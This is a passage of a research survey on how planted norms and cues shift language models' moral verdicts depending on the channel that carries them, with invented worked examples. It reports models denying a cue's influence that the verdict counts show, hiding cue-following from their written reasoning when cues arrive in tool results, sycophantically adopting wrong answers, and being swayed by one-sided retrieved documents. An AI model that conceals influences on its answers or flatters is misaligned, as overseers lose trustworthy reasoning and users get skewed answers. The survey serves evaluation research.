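- The common part is the average of the two pushed rates minus the baseline, 18.5 − 42 = −23.5 points. This is how far the model moved towards the young whichever group the user preferred.

GPT-5.2 followed the user's preference a little, but a much larger shift towards the young hid this. Blandfort and colleagues rephrased the preference in ten ways, including capitals, typing errors and the passive voice, and both versions moved GPT-5.2 towards the young with every wording.

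For Ana, the directional part is (55 − 20) / 2 = 17.5 points and the common part is 37.5 − 30 = 7.5 points towards "wrong". The common part might mean that any mention of what colleagues are expected to do makes the model stricter. The directional part is more robust than the common part because it doesn't use the baseline.

Blandfort and colleagues measure the imbalance as steerability asymmetry, the log-odds shift in one direction minus the shift in the other. For Ana it is 1.05 − 0.54 = 0.51 towards "wrong". With 100 runs per condition, an asymmetry of this size could be due to chance, although the 35-point gap between the two norms is much too large to be. Establishing the asymmetry would take roughly 450 runs per condition. The baseline enters the calculation twice, so its sampling error counts double, and an experimenter with a limited budget should give it a larger share of the runs.

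Asymmetry was common where the baseline wasn't detectably different from 50%. Of those conditions, 44.4% on triage and 39.3% on BBQ showed a significant asymmetry, or 43.0% and 28.6% after correction for the large number of tests. The BBQ result rests on only 28 conditions. On DailyDilemmas, the uncorrected rate was 8.8%, but a balanced baseline means less there because the options aren't interchangeable.

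A model can have a baseline of 50% without being undecided. GPT-5.2 saved the larger group more than 95% of the time on every factor except wealth. Because each group was the larger one equally often, always saving the larger group would give both groups about half the choices. A model could also call half of all Tellmark stories wrong while being quite certain about each one.

### Backfire

Backfire is a verdict shift opposite to the direction the norm pushes. It accounted for 17.7% of significant effects on triage, 10.5% on BBQ and 0.2% on DailyDilemmas. These rates are averaged over models and are a poor guide to any one model, because backfire varied widely between them. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 backfired in 75% of its significant effects on triage and 73% on BBQ. Most models backfired much less, and DeepSeek hardly ever did.

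Backfire rates also varied with the kind of cue. On triage, 30.9% of the significant effects of survey cues were backfires, compared with 5.0% for role-play, but on BBQ the survey figure was only 1.8%. A planted report of what most people in Tellmark think could plausibly move verdicts towards the reported view or away from it. Backfire was also twice as common on triage when a cue pushed against a preference the model already had (26.1%) as when it pushed towards it (13.1%), so an experimenter who plants norms only against a model's usual verdicts should expect more backfires.

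In the age example, the model followed the direction of the sentence slightly, and the backfire came entirely from the common part. A small pilot showed a different pattern. When GPT-5.2 chose which visa applications to process first, it picked those of a Christian parish group in 89% of runs by default. Adding a sentence that the office had typically put the parish group first cut this to 11%, and adding the matching sentence about an Islamic centre instead raised it to 98%. The directional part is −43.5 points, so the model moved against the direction of the sentences. The visa sentences described a public office's usual practice, which makes them closer to planted norms than most of the cues in the main experiment.

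Some of the models' written reasoning suggests why this happens. On triage, models that backfired often wrote about fairness or discrimination and seemed to overcorrect, such as by saving nine Nigerians over ten Americans to avoid national bias. Reasoning didn't make models steadier overall. On both triage and BBQ, it more than tripled the effect of worked examples, while appeals based on the user's wishes or feelings became less influential or stayed roughly the same. A planted-norm test should therefore use the same reasoning setting for every channel.

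Asking a model whether a norm influenced it cannot replace counting verdicts, because the model may deny an effect that the counts show. Blandfort and colleagues asked this question in a second message after some of the choices and used another model to classify the replies. In 78% of trials from significant backfires, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. Most of these trials came from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek had few backfires on triage, but it acknowledged the effect in 92% of those trials.

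### Small edits and ways of asking

The triage questions are artificial, and Ana's case is closer to the disputes people post on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, 2026) collected 2,939 of these posts and asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or answer that there was not enough information.

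They ran each original post three times and took the most common verdict as the baseline. Then they altered the posts without changing the underlying conflict. Surface edits, such as removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Changing the point of view, for instance by retelling the story in the third person, flipped 24.3%. Short additions meant to persuade, such as a mention that friends had sided with the narrator, flipped 10.8%.

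Van Nuenen and Sachdeva set their noise floor at the share of posts on which three identical runs didn't all agree. This ranged from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek, and they concluded that surface edits had largely stayed within it. The floor is too high for that comparison, because three runs have more chances to disagree than one new run has to differ from the most common verdict. With two possible verdicts, a like-for-like floor would be between a third and two thirds of the published one. GPT-4.1's flip rate for surface edits was 7.3%, above even its published floor, so trivial edits probably change some of its verdicts. The effect of point of view is far above the noise floor however it is calculated.

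Verdicts changed most often when the model blamed nobody (54.0%) and least often when it blamed the other party (8.9%). Models that gave varied verdicts on a post before any edit were also more likely to change their verdict after one. The choice of stories will affect how strong a planted norm appears, so every channel should get the same ones.

Some of the persuasive additions moved verdicts more in one direction than the other. Reporting that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone by 4.3 points. Having the narrator insist on having done nothing wrong backfired, raising that share by 1.9 points. These net changes are small compared with the flip rates, which again count changes in both directions.

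The prompt format affected verdicts more than most edits to the posts did. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared three structured formats on 1,200 original and edited posts. The first put the verdict before the explanation, the second put it after, and the third moved the task instructions into the system message while keeping the post in the user message. Verdicts matched between any two formats only 67.6% of the time.

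The third format is the most important for a test of channels. On 100 unedited posts per model, moving the instructions changed 22.5% of verdicts overall: 39% for GPT-4.1, 21% for Qwen, 19% for DeepSeek and 11% for Claude. Only the GPT-4.1 figure is clearly too large to be explained by chance. DeepSeek's is not far above the rate at which it disagrees with itself. The noise was also probably higher on these 100 posts, because they included a larger share of the fragile kinds of case than the full collection did.

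The experiment included no norm or other moral information, so it can't show how a norm's influence depends on its channel. It does show why the question must stay in the same place when researchers move the norm. Suppose a researcher moves both into the system prompt, and the share of "wrong" verdicts rises from 30% to 55%. If moving the question alone would have raised it to 45%, the new format contributed 15 points and the norm 10, but the researcher would attribute all 25 to the norm.

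If a product requires moving the question, each format needs its own baseline. Even then, a model might respond more strongly to any norm under one format than the other, so keeping the question and answer instructions fixed is much better.

### Labels and order

Many experiments ask the model to answer with a letter, and the letters can affect the result. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, examined an earlier study in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They found that sparing the old was labelled "Case 1" about three times as often as sparing the young, so a model that simply favoured "Case 1" would have appeared to favour the old.

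Oh and Demberg balanced the options and then varied the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent of the four models they tested this way, changed 19.8% of its answers when they replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". It changed 36.7% when they swapped the labels and 19.3% when they swapped the order of the scenarios. Only 12.6% of its answers stayed the same across all 16 versions of the prompt. These models are old, and some answers would presumably have changed on a re-run anyway, but guarding against these effects takes almost no extra work.

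For Ana's case, "wrong" should be option A in half the runs and option B in the other half, in every condition. This prevents a preference for one letter from being mistaken for a moral verdict, but it can also hide a failed experiment. A model that always answers "B" will call Ana's silence wrong in 50% of runs, whichever norm is planted, and even with no norm, so it will seem impartial and unaffected by the norms. Comparing the results for the two label orders before averaging them reveals the problem.

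### Placebo sentences

Adding a norm also makes the prompt longer and adds a sentence about Tellmark, workers and expectations. A placebo sentence does the same without bearing on the case. For the Tellmark norm, it might read: "In Tellmark, a worker who learns that the lift is out of order is expected to use the stairs." The difference in verdicts between the placebo and no added sentence measures the effect of adding any such text, and the difference between the norm and the placebo measures what this norm adds.

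The closest precedent for this measurement is *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), which placed irrelevant short stories before moral questions. Some stories were pleasant, such as a quiet breakfast, some unpleasant, such as an encounter with a foul-smelling drunk, and some neutral, such as untangling one's hair after a party. The researchers also asked every question without a story. The neutral stories help separate the effect of emotional content from the effect of adding any story.

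In ambiguous dilemmas, even neutral stories changed the probability of choosing an action by an average of 10 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model and counting increases and decreases alike. Shaw and colleagues read the probabilities from the models' output scores instead of sampling answers, so little of this change can be due to chance. In clear cases, a neutral story cut Llama 3.2 3B's rate of choosing the moral action from 96% to 75%, while GPT-4.1 stayed above 99%. All the models except GPT-4.1 were small, and larger current models may well be less affected.

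In another of their tests, models judged everyday behaviour with the stories in the system prompt. GPT-4.1's average probability of "wrong" was 55.0% without a story, 61.2% with a neutral one and 86.5% with an unpleasant one. Unpleasant stories therefore raised the probability by 31.5 points compared with no story, but by only 25.3 compared with neutral stories, which is the better estimate of the effect of the unpleasantness. For Gemma 3 4B, using neutral stories as the baseline raised the estimate from 48.5 points to 53.1, because neutral stories had made the model slightly more lenient.

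Experimenters can't easily guarantee that a placebo is irrelevant. In Shaw and colleagues' experiment, one model's reasoning included the possibility that an earlier experience with an untidy roommate had put the person in a bad mood and so affected the decision. Blandfort and colleagues also tried irrelevant sentences, replacing the survey about whom to save with one about which group listens to more jazz. For Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning, the jazz survey shifted the log-odds by an average of 2.94, compared with 1.63 for the survey about whom to save. Experimenters should therefore use several placebos, because any one of them may affect the verdict.

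Each channel needs the placebo in the same position as the norm, because an extra sentence may have more effect in one message than in another. The directional part of a flipped pair depends less on the placebo, because both norms add a similar sentence and much of that effect cancels. The placebo is most useful for explaining the common part. For example, GPT-5.2's move towards the young might have come from any mention of an age group. Blandfort and colleagues' controls suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. Averaged over age, gender and wealth, the user's preference about whom to save shifted GPT-5.2's log-odds by 0.99, compared with 0.36 for a preference about who should go first in a board game.

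## The effect of moving the same words from one channel to another

The channel effect is a difference between two verdict shifts. If an experimenter tests the same norm, story and question with the norm first in channel A and then in channel B,

channel effect = (rate with norm in A − baseline for A) − (rate with norm in B − baseline for B)

Each baseline contains everything its channel requires except the norm. The tool-result baseline includes a tool call that returns a placebo sentence.

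Suppose the earlier counts for Ana came from norms in the user message, and the experimenter repeats the test with both norms in a tool result. These rates of "wrong" verdicts are again invented, with 100 runs behind each:

| Channel | No norm | Norm of telling | Norm of keeping it private |
|---|---|---|---|
| User message | 30% | 55% | 20% |
| Tool result | 34% | 48% | 30% |

The norm of telling adds 25 points in the user message and 14 in the tool result, so its channel effect is 11 points. In log-odds, the shifts are 1.05 and 0.58. The directional part (half the gap between the two norms) is 17.5 points in the user message and 9 in the tool result, so its channel effect is 8.5 points.

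Neither figure would be convincing on its own, because both 95% confidence intervals include zero. The 11-point effect is calculated from four rates, each with its own sampling error, and its interval runs from about −8 to 30 points. The interval for the directional part runs from just below 0 to about 18 points. The experimenter would need roughly 600 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point effect, but only about 240 to have the same chance of detecting a directional part of the size observed.

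### What changes along with the channel

The formula keeps the words fixed, but moving them also changes other features of the input:

| Feature | System prompt | User message | Retrieved passage | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role tag | System or developer | User | Whichever message holds it | Tool |
| Order | Before the question | Before or after it | Usually before it | After it |
| Distance from the question | Grows as the conversation gets longer | Small | Small, unless there are many passages | Small, but the call comes in between |
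| Formatting | Usually instructions in prose | Conversational prose | A label, perhaps with a title | Often structured data with identifiers |
| Link to a tool call | None | None | None, unless the model ran the search | Answers a call in the model's own earlier turn |
| Announced by the user | Rarely | The user wrote it | Sometimes ("use the context below") | Sometimes, if the user asked for a lookup |

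An experimenter can match some of these features across channels. Order and formatting are fairly easy to match, and the user can announce a text whichever channel it is in. But a normal tool result always has the tool role and follows a call, so a test can't separate those two features without departing from how the interface works.

### Separating order from role

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, placed the same block of five worked examples at the start or end of the system prompt, or at the start or end of the user message. They tested ten open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks, including exam questions, arithmetic and summarising news articles.

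Two of their comparisons nearly separate the effect of order from that of role. Moving the examples from the end of the system prompt to the start of the user message changes their role but hardly changes the order. Mean accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, differed by only 0.3 percentage points between these positions. Moving the examples from the start to the end of the user message keeps their role but puts them after the question. This lowered accuracy by 20.9 points, and examples placed there were not significantly better than no examples.

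With only ten models, the 0.3-point result doesn't prove that the role had no effect. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, moving the examples from the start of the user message to the start of the system prompt changed over 20% of the answers from Llama 3 3B and under 10% of those from Llama 3 70B.

Sometimes the later position works better. Cobbina and Zhou report that 21.5% of Llama 3 70B's predictions on arithmetic problems improved when the examples were at the start of the system prompt, compared with 88% when they were at the end of the user message. So an experimenter can't correct for order by subtracting a standard amount.

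These were factual tasks, and five worked examples serve a different purpose from one sentence about a custom, so the effect may not be the same size in Ana's case. But the risk still applies, because in the simplest four-channel layout only the tool condition puts the Tellmark norm after the question.

A few extra conditions would help:

| Comparison | What mainly changes |
|---|---|
| End of system prompt against start of user message | Role |
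| Start against end of user message | Order |
| End of user message against tool result | Role, formatting and the tool call |

### System prompt against user message

In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) studied whether it matters if a model learns its user's demographic group from the system prompt or from the user's own message. They used 50 groups, such as Christians, socialists and union leaders, and tested a smaller and a larger 2024 model each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

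In the first experiment, the models wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each of the 50 kinds of user. A separate classifier scored how negative each description was, from 0 to 1. For each group, Neumann and colleagues subtracted the lowest score across users from the highest, then averaged these ranges over all groups. A high average means a model describes the same people much more negatively to some users than to others.

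The table shows the average range with the user's identity in the system prompt, minus the average range with it in the user message:

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Google | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| Anthropic | 0.227 | 0.335 |

The system prompt produced the wider range in five of the six models, and the gap was larger in each developer's larger model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest figure. It wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo that perpetuates economic inequality" when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but when the user message did so, it wrote neutrally that centrists draw on ideas from both left and right.

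The second experiment is closer to a moral judgement. The models ranked four cases by priority for a scarce resource, such as a donated organ, legal aid or emergency housing, in 40 scenarios. The user's identity had no bearing on which case deserved priority. Neumann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which for four cases without ties is

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

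Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. In the organ scenario with a Black user, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the identity was in the system prompt and A, B, C, D when it was in the user message. Five of the six pairs kept their order and one switched, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

Whether the system prompt or the user message had more influence depended on the model and on how explicitly the group was identified. Naming the group in the system prompt moved rankings further from the no-identity baseline than naming it in the user message for every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, or five of the six. When the prompt only hinted at the group through the user's tastes and habits, the user message moved the larger models' rankings further.

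The main problem is that the wording differed between the channels. The user message contained only "I am" followed by the identity. The system prompt contained "You are talking to" a person with that identity, plus an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction asks for much of the tailoring that the first experiment measured. The 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore combines the effects of the channel and the extra instruction, and we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed.

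The models also sometimes misunderstood the system prompt and wrote as if they had the identity it described, beginning some descriptions with phrases such as "As someone living with a chronic condition". This happened most with the two smaller models from Google and Anthropic. It shows that text about a person can change meaning when it moves from one channel to another.

Neumann and colleagues ran each combination of identity and scenario once per condition, at a setting that makes a model nearly always choose its most likely next word. That setting reduces random variation, but without repeated runs it is unclear how many rankings would have changed even if the condition had stayed the same. The range in the first experiment uses only the highest and lowest of 50 scores, so a single unusual description can strongly affect it.

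The first problem is easy to avoid with a planted norm. The sentence about workers in Tellmark can be identical in both channels, and any instruction to apply local customs can appear in both or in neither.

### User message against tool result

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, moved identical text from one channel to another. Their benchmark, FACE-Eval, has 5,000 prompts with a cue about what the user prefers and 100 without one. They tested 15 open-weight models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters.

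Each cue indicated a preference for one side of a contrast. One contrast was between utilitarian ethics, which judges acts by their consequences, and deontological ethics, which judges them by duties and rules. The others concerned politics, equality, deference to experts and the user's own expertise. Explicit cues summarised the preference in prose, while implicit cues were raw material, such as emails or notes, from which the model had to infer it.

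Gema and colleagues appended the cue to the user's message in the user condition. In the tool condition, they wrote a tool call into the conversation by hand and put the cue in its result. The cue came at the end of the input in both conditions, so order is a much less likely explanation for any difference between them than in a design that puts one cue before the question.

Another model judged whether each answer followed the cue. Pooled over the 15 models, answers followed explicit cues in the user message 58% of the time and implicit cues in the tool result 43% of the time. These two conditions differ in both channel and explicitness. The other two conditions fell in between, so changing only the channel shifted the pooled rate by at most 15 points.

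A model that ignored the cues and always took the same side would still have a cue-following rate of 50%, because both sides of every question got equal numbers of cues. Calculating how far the cues shifted verdicts therefore also requires knowing how often answers took the side opposite to the cue. Pooling results across models can also hide large differences between them. The two OLMo models seldom followed cues in tool results, while the two GPT-OSS models followed cues often.

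#### What the reasoning recorded

The clearest difference between the channels was in the models' written reasoning. Gema and colleagues had a judge read the reasoning without the answer and mark whether it stated an intention to tailor the answer to the user's preference. They then calculated

unrecorded following = cue-following rate × (1 − share of cue-following answers whose reasoning states the intention)

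All 15 models stated the intention less often for cues in tool results than for the same cues in user messages. The gap was 8 points for GLM 5.2 and 77 points for OLMo 3.1 32B. Unrecorded following was 3 to 21 points higher in the tool condition for every model.

In one example, a user wanted arguments for a county meeting on resettling Afghan refugees. The tool result contained the user's past messages, including one about volunteering to help refugees. GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned these messages in its reasoning and described the task there as giving balanced points, but in its answer it argued only for accepting the refugees. When the tool result suggested a conservative user, the model argued the conservative side, though it still called for balance in its reasoning.

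Tool results usually look different from something a user types, and this alone might change how a model reports using them. Gema and colleagues therefore added a version of the user message in which tags marked the same summary as a stored user profile, so that it looked like retrieved text. Unrecorded following was still detectably higher in the tool condition than in this version for 14 of the 15 models, by 3.6 to 22.9 points. The difference was practically zero for Gemma 4 E4B.

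That control makes formatting an unlikely explanation for most of the gap. The two conditions still differ in the role, the tool call, and how each model's template lays out a tool result. Training may teach models to give tool results less weight, or models may simply report the two kinds of text differently. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The median gap in unrecorded following also varied with what the tool returned. It was 4.6 points for a user profile, 13.1 for workplace chat messages and 14.8 for personal notes. These sources differ in tool name, style and content, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the variation. Testing Tellmark's norm with one tool therefore measures the shift for that tool only, and a result called "workplace customs" might produce a different shift from one called "recent messages".

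Instructing models to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because they more often followed the norm without recording it in the user condition. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

When GPT-OSS-120B went from low to high reasoning effort, the share of cue-following answers whose reasoning stated the intention to follow the cue rose from 15% to 82% for explicit user cues, but the cue-following rate barely changed. The longer reasoning may have been more informative, or it may just have given the judge more text in which to find a suitable phrase.

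Differences in how often a model mentions a norm across channels make its written reasoning a poor way to compare them. If a model mentions the planted Tellmark norm in 80% of runs when the user states it and 20% when a tool returns it, the norm could still have changed the verdict equally often in both channels.

#### The ethics results

Gema and colleagues report separate results for the two sides of each contrast only for the user message. On ethics, the most balanced of the five contrasts, the rate for utilitarian cues minus the rate for deontological cues ranged from −26 to +9 points across the 15 models and was within 10 points of zero for 13 of them.

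By comparison, every model followed egalitarian cues more often than elitist ones, by 35 to 69 points. A planted norm that appeals to equality may therefore seem much stronger than its flipped version in any channel. These figures come from about 100 prompts per model for each type of cue, and the cues described the user's outlook, whereas the Tellmark norm describes what a community expects. There is no corresponding figure for tool results, so these figures can't be used to estimate how the channel affects answers to ethical questions.

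### Tool result against plain text

A tool result might have more influence than ordinary text because it appears to be something the model has looked up. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested this in three experiments with Claude Opus 5. In each conversation, the model had to give the code for an item named by a meaningless identifier. It could answer AMBER, ORCHID, SABLE or ABSTAIN. Its only evidence was one message that assigned the item a code.

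In the trials that tested false claims, the assigned code was wrong. The table shows how often the model repeated it:

| Experiment | Comparison text | Comparison text names the item | Tool result names the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (9 August) | An earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 22 | 14 of 24 |
| Second (13 August) | An earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 24 | 7 of 24 |
| Third (14 August) | An announced record in the user message | 60 of 60 | 57 of 60 |

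In each of these comparisons, the conversation contained both a tool result and the comparison text. One assigned a code to the item in question and the other assigned a code to an unrelated item, and Bronder swapped these assignments between conditions. This kept the number and order of messages the same, which is a better control than adding a tool call in only one condition.

#### Why the advantage disappeared

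The first two experiments seem to show that the tool result had clearly more influence than the other text. The second experiment was a planned replication. If the two texts were equally influential, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 200 tries.

But the comparison text, the assistant's statement, had no effect. In the first experiment, the model never gave the wrong code when no message assigned the item a code either (0 of 24). The tool result was also a specific record that the user had asked the model to retrieve, while the assistant's statement was an unsupported remark. That statement came from the model's own earlier turn, which is not one of the four channels that a deployer, user, search step or tool controls.

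In the third experiment, Bronder made the comparison text much harder to ignore. The user named two records in advance and asked the model to inspect both. The final user turn contained the tool result, then the second record as ordinary text with the same fields, and then the question. The ordinary text now led the model to give the wrong code every time.

The tool result's rate also rose, from 29% in the second experiment to 95% in the third. Its role was the same in both, so the role can't explain the rise. The announcement is a plausible cause, but the system prompt and the layout also changed, and the experiments don't establish how much the announcement contributed.

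#### Why 57 and 60 don't prove equality

The planned test in the third experiment was for whether the tool result had more influence than the plain text. It gave p = 1, the weakest possible evidence for an advantage. This result was inevitable because the plain text scored 60 out of 60, which the tool result could at best have tied.

The 95% confidence interval for the tool result's rate minus the plain text's runs from about −14 to 2 percentage points, which limits how far ahead the tool result could be on that scale. In log-odds, after adding 0.5 to each count, the interval runs from roughly −5 to 1, and an advantage of 1 would move a verdict's probability from 50% to 73%. The result is therefore compatible with the plain text having far more influence, with no difference, or with the tool result having an advantage that would matter for a question with a less certain verdict.

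The plain record was also always closer to the question, because Anthropic's interface requires a tool result to come before ordinary text in the same turn. The model abstained in all three runs where the tool result did not produce the wrong code. This might reflect a small preference for the later record, but three runs are too few to tell.

An experimenter could adapt this design for Ana. The user would announce a search result and a note about Tellmark, one containing the norm and the other a placebo sentence, and the experimenter would swap the norm and the placebo between conditions. The experimenter could use a story whose action the model calls wrong about half the time, so that the verdicts could shift in either direction.

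#### Other things that changed the rate

The drop from 14 to 7 out of 24 happened in four days with the same kind of prompt. A change this large would happen by chance 8% or 2% of the time, depending on the test, and Bronder chose both tests after seeing the data. Either way, if the user channel were tested on Monday and the tool channel on Friday, a change over time could be mistaken for an effect of the channel. In the third experiment, Bronder ran matching trials from the two conditions next to each other and alternated which came first.

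The choice of arbitrary code affected the results. In the first experiment, the model repeated a wrong SABLE from the tool result in 8 of 8 trials but a wrong AMBER in only 2 of 8. When the assigned code was correct, the model gave it in 11 of 12 trials, so its answers depended on the record and not only on a preference for one code.

A warning inside the tool result didn't help. Bronder added ten fields about the record, including one that marked the record's support as "unchecked". The model repeated the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials, about as often as before, but gave the correct code in only 3 of 12 trials, down from 11. The fields also changed the record's length and order, so the experiment can't isolate the warning's effect.

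In a separate run, the model could check the code with a reliable tool before answering. It checked in all 144 conversations and never repeated a wrong code. In Ana's case, a tool could show whether Tellmark has a certain custom, but not whether she did wrong.

As with the nonsense-word norms, the model had no earlier view for the record to overturn, and it may have repeated the code because that was a sensible way to complete the task. In Ana's case, the model has an existing view to weigh the norm against. Bronder's experiments can't show whether this would make the channel matter more, or whether the existing view would dominate and make the channel matter less.

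### Retrieved passages

The available evidence on retrieved text is about the mix of passages. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked models 210 questions on 42 controversial topics in areas such as public policy and the ethics of technology. Before each answer, a search step gave the model five documents from a collection. The researchers made a separate collection for each side, adding documents that argued only that side. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and judged that their sources supported the claims.

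A judging model scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposal, 0 if neutral and −1 if it opposed it. The table shows the average scores for Claude Opus 4.8. The first column shows the average share of added documents among all those arguing about each topic, not among the five documents the model read.

| Share of added documents | Added documents support | Added documents oppose |
|---|---|---|
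| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

The two collections work like a direction-flipped pair. At the highest share, the directional part is (0.373 + 0.325) / 2 = 0.35 on the scale from −1 to +1. It ranges from 0.21 to 0.40 for the four other models that Yang and colleagues tested at that share. The lowest figure is for Gemma 4 31B, which scored +0.318 with supporting documents but only −0.095 with opposing ones.

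The instructions probably made these effects larger by restricting the model to the retrieved documents and forbidding it to refuse on the grounds that the evidence was limited. A model with more freedom to draw on its training might have changed its answers less.

Yang and colleagues also tested a balanced selection of two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one. At the 18.9% share, this reduced Claude's scores to +0.153 and +0.038. When they kept the one-sided selection but warned the model that it might be unbalanced, the scores were +0.256 and −0.291. Balancing the documents therefore had much more effect than the warning. Doing both brought the scores close to zero.

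The experiment shows that retrieved text can influence answers to contested questions. It doesn't show whether the retrieved channel strengthens or weakens that influence, because the documents always reached the model through the search step. The same five documents might have changed Claude's answers just as much if a user had pasted them into a message.

A retrieved norm's influence may depend on the other passages retrieved with it. When a sentence about Tellmark appears alone under the heading "Retrieved passage", nothing else in the retrieved text can contradict it, but when it appears among five passages, several of them may. If the experimenter adds the norm to a document collection and relies on the search step to find it, the result will also depend on how often the search succeeds.

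An experimenter could isolate the channel's effect by using the same five passages throughout, with the norm or its placebo always third. In separate runs, the whole set would go in the system prompt, in a tool result, in the user message under a retrieval label, and in the user message without that label.

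## The source named in the text and the channel that carries it

Researchers use the word "source" for both the channel that carries the norm and the named source, which is the speaker or authority that the text credits with it. Either can change without the other. For example, a user can quote an ethics board, and a search tool can return a stranger's forum comment.

| Channel | Forum commenter | Ethics board |
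|---|---|---|
| User message | The user types: "A commenter on a Tellmark forum writes that a worker who learns that a colleague is looking for another job is expected to tell the employer." | The user types the same sentence, with "The Tellmark Workplace Ethics Board" as the writer |
| Tool result | A search returns the commenter's sentence | A search returns the board's sentence |

Moving along a row changes the named source, and moving down a column changes the channel. Suppose an experimenter runs each cell with both the norm of telling and its flipped twin, and finds these directional parts (half the gap between the two norms, in percentage points). The numbers are invented:

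| Channel | Forum commenter | Ethics board |
|---|---|---|
| User message | 8 | 20 |
| Tool result | 10 | 24 |

Naming the board instead of the commenter adds 12 points in the user message and 14 in the tool result. Moving the text from the user message to the tool result adds 2 points for the commenter and 4 for the board. A researcher who compared only a forum comment in the user message with a board's page in a tool result would find a 16-point difference, and might attribute all of it to the tool.

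The interaction is how much the effect of naming the board depends on the channel, here (24 − 10) − (20 − 8) = 2 points. There is some reason to expect an interaction, because the model can't check that the board wrote the sentence, and a user might misquote or invent it, whereas a search tool normally copies what it finds. That doubt matters less for a commenter, whose opinion carries little weight anyway. But the estimate combines eight measured rates, and with 100 runs per rate, its 95% confidence interval extends roughly 14 points either side.

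The closest experiments to this design use factual questions or formatting instructions instead of moral verdicts.

### The same wrong answer from different speakers

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave multiple-choice exam questions to two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna). They kept the questions that a model answered correctly and added one sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make the error tempting, they chose the wrong option to which another model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave the highest score. They attributed the endorsement to the user ("I believe the answer is ..."), a friend or other ordinary person, an expert, a reference work, several sources in agreement, or a lookup tool that the model had called.

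The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when a credible source endorsed it than when the user did, and somewhat more often when the user endorsed it than when an ordinary third party did. Neither sycophancy nor weighing evidence explains this pattern alone, because sycophancy should have given the user the most influence, and weighing evidence should have given the user's guess about the same influence as a friend's.

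The models also followed an unnamed source more often when the researchers described it as more reliable, with stated accuracies of 20%, 50% and 90%. In another test, the user and an outside source each endorsed a different wrong answer in the same prompt. When the models changed their answer, they sided with the more credible source more often than with the user.

#### A tool result and a user's report of it

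The comparison closest to the Tellmark table is between the lookup tool's result and a user's statement that the tool had returned that answer. For most models, the user's report had nearly as much influence as the result. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect arises largely because a lookup seems like strong evidence, and only partly because of the channel that carries it.

The wording differed, though, since the tool returned a bare data field and the user wrote a sentence. The tool's name and description also implied that it held the answer to that question, which gave the model much more reason to agree than a search for workplace customs would. The board's page itself might therefore outweigh a user's report that "the search returned the board's page" by a wider margin.

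#### Does it matter who reads the answer?

A user who states a view may also want to hear it confirmed. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief had about the same influence in both conditions.

To check that the models understood this, the researchers asked them who would receive the response. They also gave them a choice between an option that earned points only if the user received the response and one that earned a fixed number regardless. But in both conditions the researchers told the models that their score depended only on correctness, which removed much of the reason to please anyone. The experiment is good evidence against models agreeing only when the user will see the response, but weaker evidence about whether training for human approval caused their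 tendency to agree.

#### Models that defer less also accept less help

Shapira and colleagues then added questions that the models had first got wrong, so that in half of the questions the user or a credible source endorsed the correct answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and the credible source's in 27%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 was therefore reluctant to accept suggestions from experts, textbooks and tools as well as from users, including when its first answer was wrong. The 27% covers equal numbers of correct and incorrect suggestions, so it doesn't measure how often Opus 5 accepted corrections.

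How much a model defers overall is different from how much the named source affects it. In the same figures, replacing the user with a credible source raised the log-odds of adopting the suggestion by about 0.3 for Opus 5 and about 2.6 for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 deferred more than Opus 5 to every speaker, but it also distinguished more between them.

System prompts that discouraged deference to the user also made models less likely to adopt suggestions from credible sources, although the prompts mentioned only the user. In the four large models, the reductions in deference to the user and to credible sources correlated at 0.87. A deployer's routine instruction not to flatter could therefore shrink the effect of naming the ethics board in every cell of the Tellmark table, so the instruction should be the same in all cells.

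### Rank, expertise and consensus against message roles

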